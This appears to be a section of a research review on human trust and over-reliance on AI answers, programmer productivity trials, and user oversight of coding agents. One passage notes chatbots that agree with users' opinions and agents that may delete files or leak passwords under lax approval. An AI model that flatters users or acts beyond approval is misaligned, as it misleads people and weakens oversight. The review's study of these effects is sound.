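An older experiment on checking factual claims supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people who received a model's explanation or retrieved text were too confident when they judged a claim wrongly. Explanations led to somewhat lower confidence than retrieved text did, but for correct judgements as well as mistaken ones.

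Links were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open links. Even when people opened a link, almost two thirds of their answers repeated Theta's mistake.

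These links were also unusually good, because the researchers had checked that the pages existed and addressed the question. Links to unrelated pages might still reassure the many people who do not open them. When links accompanied a wrong answer with no explanation, fewer participants accepted it, but participants' confidence in their own answers rose.

In this experiment, adding an explanation to links raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7. If those figures stayed the same, explanations would make people more accurate once the system was right more than about 57% of the time, because there would be enough right answers to outweigh the larger effect on wrong ones. Above that level, leaving out explanations would reduce over-reliance but also lower people's accuracy.

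Contradictions also made people more cautious. In its wrong version, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, which is roughly half. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself in this way, 70% of participants still agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

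The researchers had first watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT to answer questions. Its first answer was right in 34 of 47 attempts. People ended up agreeing with 33 of those right answers and nine of the 13 wrong ones, and they were as confident when accepting an error as a correct answer. Asking ChatGPT to explain further or reconsider seldom changed their final answer.

### Agreement with the user, and deciding first

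People may also trust an answer because it matches what they already thought, and the Theta experiment gives some indirect evidence of this. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answer was usually the one people would have guessed. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with wrong answers 11 points more often than with right ones and felt more confident in their own choice. Many of them would have given the same answer without Theta, so the result doesn't show how much Theta's agreement affected them.

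Agreement is a poor cue to reliability on difficult questions. If most people share a mistaken belief, a system that repeats it will seem reliable, and one that corrects it will seem wrong. A chatbot that adapts to its user makes this worse, because its agreement then depends more on the user's opinion than on the facts. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot approved of most participants' plans and earned high ratings for trustworthiness, but the experiment did not vary agreement separately from the length and reasoning of its responses.

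In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think for themselves when using an AI: having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, making them wait for the suggestion, and making them ask for it. As a group, these designs led the 199 participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation did. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

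Committing to an answer before seeing advice can also make people cling to their own guess. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants estimated first and gave even very good advice too little weight. Deciding first therefore probably protects a doctor who knows the subject more than it protects a patient who doesn't. People without specialist training correctly answer only about 35% of multiple-choice questions like those in Steyvers's study, so their first choice would often be a bad reason to reject the AI's.

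### Summaries at the top of a search page

People often cannot tell whether an AI's answer to a disputed question is right, even after reading further. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

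Both kinds of summary moved attitudes slightly in their own direction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summary about harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries at the top changed attitudes slightly more than those in the middle.

These readers were not necessarily making a mistake, since each summary may have contained true statements. But the views of two people who searched for the same topic would have diverged because their summaries stressed different facts, and neither would have known what the other had read.

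Summaries about benefits had no detectable effect on the attitudes of people with low general trust in AI, but summaries about harms moved attitudes to a similar extent whatever people's level of trust. People who say they distrust AI can therefore still be influenced by it. The experiment measured attitudes after participants read a mock page, so it's unclear how long the effect would last or how it would compare with the effect of reading many summaries over several months.

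### Generalising from a few answers

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything they might ask it, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. This usually works with people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learnt single-variable calculus first, so success on the harder subject is good evidence that they can do the easier one. A language model did not have to learn them in that order, so its success on the harder subject is weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

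Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example of how a more capable model can produce worse results. Suppose a user has 30 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model can do only arithmetic, and the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a short trial, the user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 30 correctly. Because the second model does well on multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can also do single-variable calculus and gives it all 90 questions. It gets the 30 single-variable questions wrong.

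To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected nearly 19,000 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of test. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer (46% in a statistical model of their judgements) than after a right one (32%).

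People infer more about a model from a wrong answer to an easy question than from a right one. A correct answer about a basic colour barely changed their confidence in the model's ability to answer chemistry questions, but a wrong answer lowered it. This inference would be sensible about a person, but with a language model it can lead people to reject a useful tool because of an odd slip.

How sure a person should be before using a model depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α. If b is the probability that the answer will be right, using the model is worthwhile when

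b − α(1 − b) ≥ 0, or b ≥ α/(1 + α).

If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, a person need only be 50% sure the model will succeed before using it. If a mistake would do 99 times as much harm, they should be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well their results matched people's expectations at different thresholds. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best.

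The reversal could be due to chance, because the scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the researchers calculated them from 500 pairs of questions. It matters more that all the scores were low. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people doubted that a model could answer the questions it got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that, after seeing one other answer, people would still have given the model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The researchers hadn't asked people about every pair, so they estimated these beliefs with a program trained on the survey.

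GPT-4 is now several generations old, but AI models' abilities are still uneven. AI models were solving famous open problems when the early-career mathematician got a faulty proof of a small lemma, though the proof may have come from a weaker model. Someone who had heard only about the open problems would have expected the lemma to be easy for AI.

Feedback on past accuracy should help users calibrate their trust, but they need more of it than they might think. A system that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will answer all of 20 questions correctly about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a perfect record over a week of questions proves little. Convincing errors are also the hardest to notice, so a user's impression of a chatbot's record will probably be too favourable. After an obvious mistake, however, people may stop using a system that still performs better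 than they do, as in the forecasting experiments.

### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Most people asked to predict the relationship expected the opposite. In each of four groups, 64% to 74% thought people who knew more about AI would want it more. All 36 executives asked at a European insurer would have aimed AI products at the better informed.

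Most of their results showed the opposite. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much of four assignments they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (the whole assignment, submitted unchanged). For every ten more questions a student got right, the rating was about half a point lower on average. In a larger study, people who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared its effects more, but were slightly more interested in AI products. In this report's terms, they were more accepting of AI but trusted it less.

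Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can predict whether people will laugh at a joke may imagine that it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows that it matches patterns is less impressed. Weizenbaum had noticed awe fade in the same way when people learned how ELIZA worked. Consistent with this explanation, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more about AI were keener to use it for them.

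The first of the seven studies is weaker evidence than the others. It compared 27 countries and found that people were less enthusiastic about AI in countries with more AI expertise. But it measured expertise by things like AI job titles, courses and programming activity, which reveal little about what the average citizen knows. The opinion poll also dates from late 2021, before ChatGPT.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) challenges another of the studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. He reanalysed the data and found that the link between knowing less about AI and using it more came mainly from image generators, scheduling tools, website designers and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used one of these tools rose from 50% among people who knew very little about AI to 82% among those who knew a great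 deal. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. When he included the original study's control variables, however, people who knew less did report using writing assistants more often.

Careless answers could also contribute. A person who clicks at random will fail a test about AI and will also claim to use tools that most people have never tried. This would affect the figures for rare tools more than those for ChatGPT, which is the pattern Inouzhe Valdes found. It might also produce the reversal between tasks, because random clicks average out near the middle of a scale. Random clickers would therefore seem keen on AI for tasks where most people prefer a human, and reluctant where most prefer AI. The original study excluded people who failed an attention check, and its result survived an adjustment for general knowledge,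 which should have removed part of any such effect.

These studies don't show that knowledge of AI improves calibration, because they measured how much people wanted AI, not whether they used it well. The small ChatGPT study offers a hint that it might. Nine of its 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. The three who firmly rejected that idea all knew a lot about language models.

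### Six months with ChatGPT

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people become better judges with practice. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Each time, they received the same four mathematics problems and could use ChatGPT. The hardest was to maximise a profit under several constraints.

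| The hardest problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| Thought the solution was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Could prove it was correct, by their own account | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| Answers that were correct | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Confidence rose while accuracy stayed at about half. Hümmer and colleagues see this as a change in what limits problem-solving, from finding a solution to checking it. Participants seemed partly aware of the difficulty. The share who said they could check solutions to difficult problems in general fell from 86% in the first survey to 68% in the third.

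The study is too small to establish a trend. Its three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left and others joined between surveys, and the researchers ran no significance tests. One table gives 13% for correct answers in the third survey, but the published count of 11 out of 23 is 48%.

The rows of the table also describe different groups. Only people who had used ChatGPT were supposed to say whether they thought the solution was correct, but the accuracy figure covers everyone who submitted an answer. In a group this small, 94% can only mean 15 people out of 16. Even if all 11 correct answers came from those 15, the other four were confident and wrong. So there was some overconfidence, but perhaps much less than the 46-point gap between 94% and 48% suggests.

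### Better models, rarer mistakes

Together, the experiments support the limited conclusion that people respond more reliably to how an answer looks than to whether it is right. Extra length and fluent reasons make people more likely to believe both good and bad answers. Genuine sources, visible contradictions and expressions of doubt that match the model's own probabilities help people tell good answers from bad ones, because they carry information about the particular answer. But they help only a little when people lack the time or knowledge to follow them up.

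This probably still holds for current systems, since it depends on readers as much as on models. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over, because the experiments used models or questions with high error rates. In the Theta experiment, participants who saw only links rejected 27% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. If 50 answers out of 100 were right, they would reject about 13 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which is slightly better than rejecting at random. If 98 were right and people's habits did not change, they would reject about 26 right answers and less than one wrong one, so most of their rejections would be mistaken.

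People would presumably notice that the system had improved and reject fewer answers, but they would then be more likely to miss the two errors. General scepticism is therefore poor advice for users of an accurate system. They need to know which answers to doubt, and a model's own probabilities may be a better guide than a reader's impression of its prose.

The tasks have changed too. A person who asks an AI agent to write a program receives hours of work instead of one answer, and may be able to test the program by running it. None of these experiments covers that situation. Nearly all of them also gave people questions outside their own expertise, so they provide little evidence about how programmers judge code or doctors judge diagnoses. They apply best to people asking about unfamiliar subjects, which is one of the main reasons people use chatbots.

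## What people do: trials at work and usage records

People can misjudge how AI affects their own work, even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. The best evidence comes from programmers doing their ordinary jobs on code they knew very well.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

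Programmers normally choose when to use AI. If they choose it mainly for easy tasks, those tasks will finish quickly whether or not the AI helps. A coin toss spreads easy and hard tasks roughly evenly between the two conditions, and the researchers used the programmers' forecasts to adjust for the remaining difference in difficulty. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

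| | Minutes when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Prediction by economists | 61 |
| Prediction by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

With only 16 programmers measured, the true time could plausibly be from 102 to 139 minutes. But even 102 is well above the 80 minutes the programmers believed it took.

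The programmers who believed AI had sped them up also recorded the working times that show the slowdown. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare their times on the same task with and without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

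They used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed, though nobody required them to. They relied on it because they expected it to save time, when in fact it slowed them down. Some also said that the experiment led them to use it more than usual.

This result is out of date as a measurement of what AI can do. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects so well that the AI could tell them little. But the gap between what they believed and what was measured still matters for interpreting surveys, including Wiley's finding that 85% of researchers felt more efficient with AI.

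### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, of newer tools with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the estimates had changed direction, with tasks taking 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers and 4% less among the new ones. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

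METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many programmers did not want to take part because they might be randomly assigned to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI saves 18 hours on each of three and nothing on the rest. If the programmer submits only the other seven, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

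The refusals are evidence of reliance. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. But the refusals do not prove that AI made these programmers faster, since the programmers in the first trial had wrongly expected it to save them time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the coin toss.

In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median increase was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people do extra tasks once those tasks become quick. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken a week, but the chart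 may not be worth a week's work.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

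Records of finished work suggest that the newer tools do speed up individual programmers. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more code than an experienced programmer could write in 24 hours without AI. This finding relies on AI models' estimates of how long the code would take to write without AI. The contributors were also working on an AI company's own product, so they are hardly typical programmers.

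A programmer's use of AI tools may create extra work for colleagues. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. Programmers can therefore correctly believe they are working faster without noticing that someone else now spends longer checking the result.

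### Eight weeks with an office assistant

In 2025 North Carolina's transport department gave about 175 of its 11,000 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports what these employees thought of Copilot before they had access and again in the eighth week. Of these employees, 124 gave usable answers both times.

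On a five-point scale, the average rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62. Ratings for ease of use (3.60 to 3.69), intention to use Copilot (3.80 to 3.88) and trust (3.20 to 3.24) rose by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The employees evidently found Copilot less useful than they had hoped, but they still intended to use it and trusted it about as much as before.

They seem to have been disappointed with particular tasks. About three quarters had expected to use Copilot for data and charts, but only 43% said afterwards that they had. For summarising, 88% had expected to use it and 92% did. The share concerned about accuracy fell from about three quarters to 44%, while the share concerned about jobs and skills rose from 17% to 44%. Average trust may have stayed the same because the trust questions also covered sensitive data and depending on Copilot "at critical moments",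 and the department had told employees to avoid risky uses.

Shoghli and colleagues also divided the employees into three groups according to their first answers. The table shows how the same people's average ratings changed.

| Group at the start | People | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 35 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.61 | 2.84 |
| Cautiously positive | 70 | 4.01 | 3.81 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
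| Champions | 19 | 4.75 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 3.53 |
| Everyone | 124 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.20 | 3.24 |

By the end, 14 of the 35 sceptics had answers typical of the middle group, and 13 of the 19 champions had become less enthusiastic. Shoghli and colleagues conclude that experience corrected expectations that had been too low or too high. But much of this movement could have happened without Copilot, through regression to the mean. People's answers vary from week to week, so someone who gives unusually high or low ratings one week will probably give less extreme ones the next time.

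The spread of the answers hardly changed, with the standard deviation going from 0.77 to 0.74 for trust and from 0.71 to 0.73 for usefulness. If experience had really brought the two extremes together, the answers should have been less spread out at the end. Some people may still have really changed their minds, as long as about as many moved away from the middle as towards it.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the whole group's average rating of usefulness fell. Disappointment is the most likely reason, but the employees also received weekly training, and the second survey covered what Copilot had done rather than what it would do. A comparison group of another 175 employees, answering the same questions while they waited for access, would have shown how many "sceptics" and "champions" change groups without using Copilot, and whether the average falls anyway.

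### What scientists do after ChatGPT answers

Message records avoid some of the problems of memory and self-report. Liao and colleagues analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's plan for academic researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise what it had written. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

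A follow-up doesn't clearly show whether the user trusts the answer. Suppose a chemist asks why a reaction failed, and ChatGPT attributes the failure to the temperature. The chemist might check the answer ("Are you sure?"), correct it ("No, I kept it at 20 degrees"), or ask for further explanation ("What would happen at 40 degrees?"). A chemist who asks for further explanation may well accept the answer and want to build on it. The higher rate of follow-ups on expert questions could mean that ChatGPT makes more mistakes on them, that scientists notice more of its mistakes there, or that scientists care most about these questions.

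The lack of a response after the other two thirds of requests is just as hard to interpret. The scientist may have accepted the answer, given up on it, or checked it outside the conversation, in the laboratory or against a published paper. The OpenAI team also questioned 251 of the scientists, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. About 45% said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value to them.

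The records also show behaviour that people might not readily admit in a survey. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages into categories, and nobody read them to check the sorting.

### Letting agents act without approval

An AI agent that writes software also has to take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each one, though users could switch the requests off. Their choices are a record of how closely they supervise it.

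Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

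Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action can refuse it and has little need to interrupt. But an agent that works for longer also gives people more time to interrupt it. Like follow-ups, interruptions have several causes. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came from people who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from people who already had enough help to continue alone.

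Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93%, and describes a participant who clicked through repeated requests without looking at them closely. A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, though, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

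Programmers' own accounts suggest that many approve agents' actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so. These people may trust the agent to act more than they trust its code, or they may not think of a permission request as something to check. Reviewing the code may not reveal that an agent has deleted a file or leaked a password.

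People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than people who did not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong, but carry on because they still find the agents worth it. If so, bad experiences reduce reliance less than the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest.

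### Experience or self-selection?

The rise from 20% to over 40% could reflect users growing more trusting with experience, which Anthropic calls a "steady accumulation of trust", or it could reflect which users stayed. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always let it run freely while 80 always approve each step. Many of the 80 find the approvals tedious and stop using the agent. If 12 of the first group and 18 of the second remain at session 750, then 40% of the remaining users (12 out of 30) let it run freely, even though none of them changed their behavior.

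Anthropic's figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a person had to start about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Approving every action was the default, and some of these users may have wanted to turn it off from the start but taken a while to find the setting.

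People differ a great deal in how much freedom they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked programmers how much they gave in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. General differences between programmers explained about 28% of the variation, and general differences between kinds of work only 2%. The remaining 70% includes each person's own pattern across tasks as well as measurement error. If willingness to delegate is partly a personal trait, any comparison of new and experienced users needs to follow the same people over time.

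Even a panel study would not show whether people came to trust AI because of their own experience or because the AI improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If both figures are right, less supervision may have been a sensible response to a better tool, which would suggest that the staff's trust was well calibrated. A stronger test would give randomly chosen people early access to the same model and later compare them with people who had waited.

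How much work people delegate to AI also varies with their expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A version of Claude judged how well each user knew the subject of the task. A typical message from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert to about 12. Experts may trust Claude more, but they can also give instructions precise enough for a long stretch of work and judge the result at the end. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

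The same records will be harder to interpret from now on. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission requests with an automated safety check in new sessions on most of its plans, so more sessions will run without human approval whether or not people trust Claude more.

### Work that passed from people to AI

Most workers do not use programming agents. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Ipsos surveyed a probability sample of 1,106 employed American adults in July about ten common work tasks. Of these workers, 20% said AI had taken over all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. The most common was data analysis, mentioned by 7% of workers. The result does not mean that AI had taken over a fifth of their work, or that anyone had lost a job.

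This survey relies on employees' own accounts of their behaviour, and those who hide their AI use at work may not have mentioned it here either. Respondents reported using 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and said only 5% needed major reworking. Light editing could mean that the output was good or that nobody read it closely. Only 6% of the output was used unchanged, so most workers evidently do at least look at what AI gives them.

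Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. METR's first trial is a reason for some caution about these estimates, since people who have stopped doing a task by hand have no recent experience of doing it without AI to compare against.

Giving a colleague's work to AI is a strong form of reliance, because the team also loses whatever the colleague would have noticed while doing it. But the team may have little choice. *Vibe Coding* reports that the e-commerce company Shopify requires teams to show why AI can't do a job before they ask for more staff.

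## Do attitudes follow what AI can measurably do?

AI systems have improved enormously since 2022, and surveys have found that people use them more but are also more concerned about them. Some attitudes have followed capability more closely than others. People's beliefs about what AI can do today seem to match the available measurements fairly well, but their expectations of what it will do next have lagged behind events. Their trust in its output has barely changed, and their approval of it depends largely on things other than its capability.

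### What people think AI can do now

The release of ChatGPT was a good test of whether a visible advance changes beliefs about AI. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes two surveys by the researchers Jason Jones and Steven Skiena, one before the release, in March 2021, and one after it, in April 2023. Each asked nearly 500 American adults about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Americans believed more strongly in 2023 that such a system was possible, and they were more opposed to giving it human rights. They were weakly in favour of building it in both surveys.

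Google closed its survey service between the two dates, so Jones and Skiena moved to Prolific, the paid-research website whose British users were unusually keen on chatbots. Such people may always have thought AGI achievable. But they would probably also have been more willing to see someone build it, and answers to that question did not change, so the new platform explains at most part of the change in beliefs about whether AGI is achievable. However, each group was so small that the surveys could have missed a modest change in approval.

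What people mean by "AI" also matters. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, though the question's wording changed slightly. Many people who judge AI are therefore judging chatbots, which half of adults do not use, but test scores usually describe the best available system.

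*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov ran for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how well AI could currently do each of 14 work tasks and how much AI they wanted for each task in their own job. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, and 44% thought so for service and support. These figures may overstate the public's confidence because "at least as good" included the middle of five answers, which undecided people often choose. The respondents were also volunteers, so they may not represent all Americans.

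People were more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it was better at. But even for research, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought AI does research as well as a person and still not wanted it in their job. Willingness to use AI could also affect how people rate its ability, since someone who hates dealing with automated customer service may rate it harshly.

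These ratings have no outside standard. Anthropic came closer to one with its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026 and linked to usage records for about 9,700 Claude users. The survey asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic then compared their answers with the share of each occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, and with the share that a language model could do in theory.

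Workers' estimates were higher in occupations where Claude did more of the work, as would be expected if beliefs follow capability. The estimates generally fell between the observed share and the theoretical one. Exceeding the observed share doesn't prove overconfidence, because workers may know of tasks that AI could do but that few people have yet given it. The observed share also measures use, so it can include tasks that Claude does badly.

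People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers may know parts of the job that beginners haven't seen yet. They also have more to lose from admitting that a machine can do their job, and may be showing the AI effect. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its respondents are far from typical. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

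### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

American adults and Anthropic staff had similar views of which tasks AI could already do as well as a skilled professional, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 10,980 adults with 1,334 staff in August 2026 on eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups differed greatly in their expectations for 2030 and their experience of saving time with AI.

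| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with a job, and the last covers only those who use AI at work. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left these people out. If they were counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% would fall to between 31% and 34%.

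Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI, not in their views of how the labour market works. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. It makes sense that staff who use the newest models every day would expect faster progress. But people who already expected fast progress were also more likely to join an AI company, and many staff gain if the company succeeds. Their work may also suit AI better than the average job does, in which case the same model would save them more time.

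The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave a median growth rate for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The model calculated these rates from the answers, and respondents may not believe them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of the public and the median employee of an AI company both expected growth of only 2.5% a year. People may expect a great deal of the technology without drawing the conclusion about growth that an economist would.

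When the public survey was repeated in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, five points more than in August, though the median answer for the growth rate hardly changed. The samples were large enough that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem that month, so some people may have been reacting to news of AI's progress in mathematics, but nobody asked them about this. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is arguably a Nobel-level discovery even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. In August, most Americans with an opinion had not expected a discovery of that rank by 2030.

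### Who underestimated progress

Specialists made the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table includes results from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI model completes with 80% success, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

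| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
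| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

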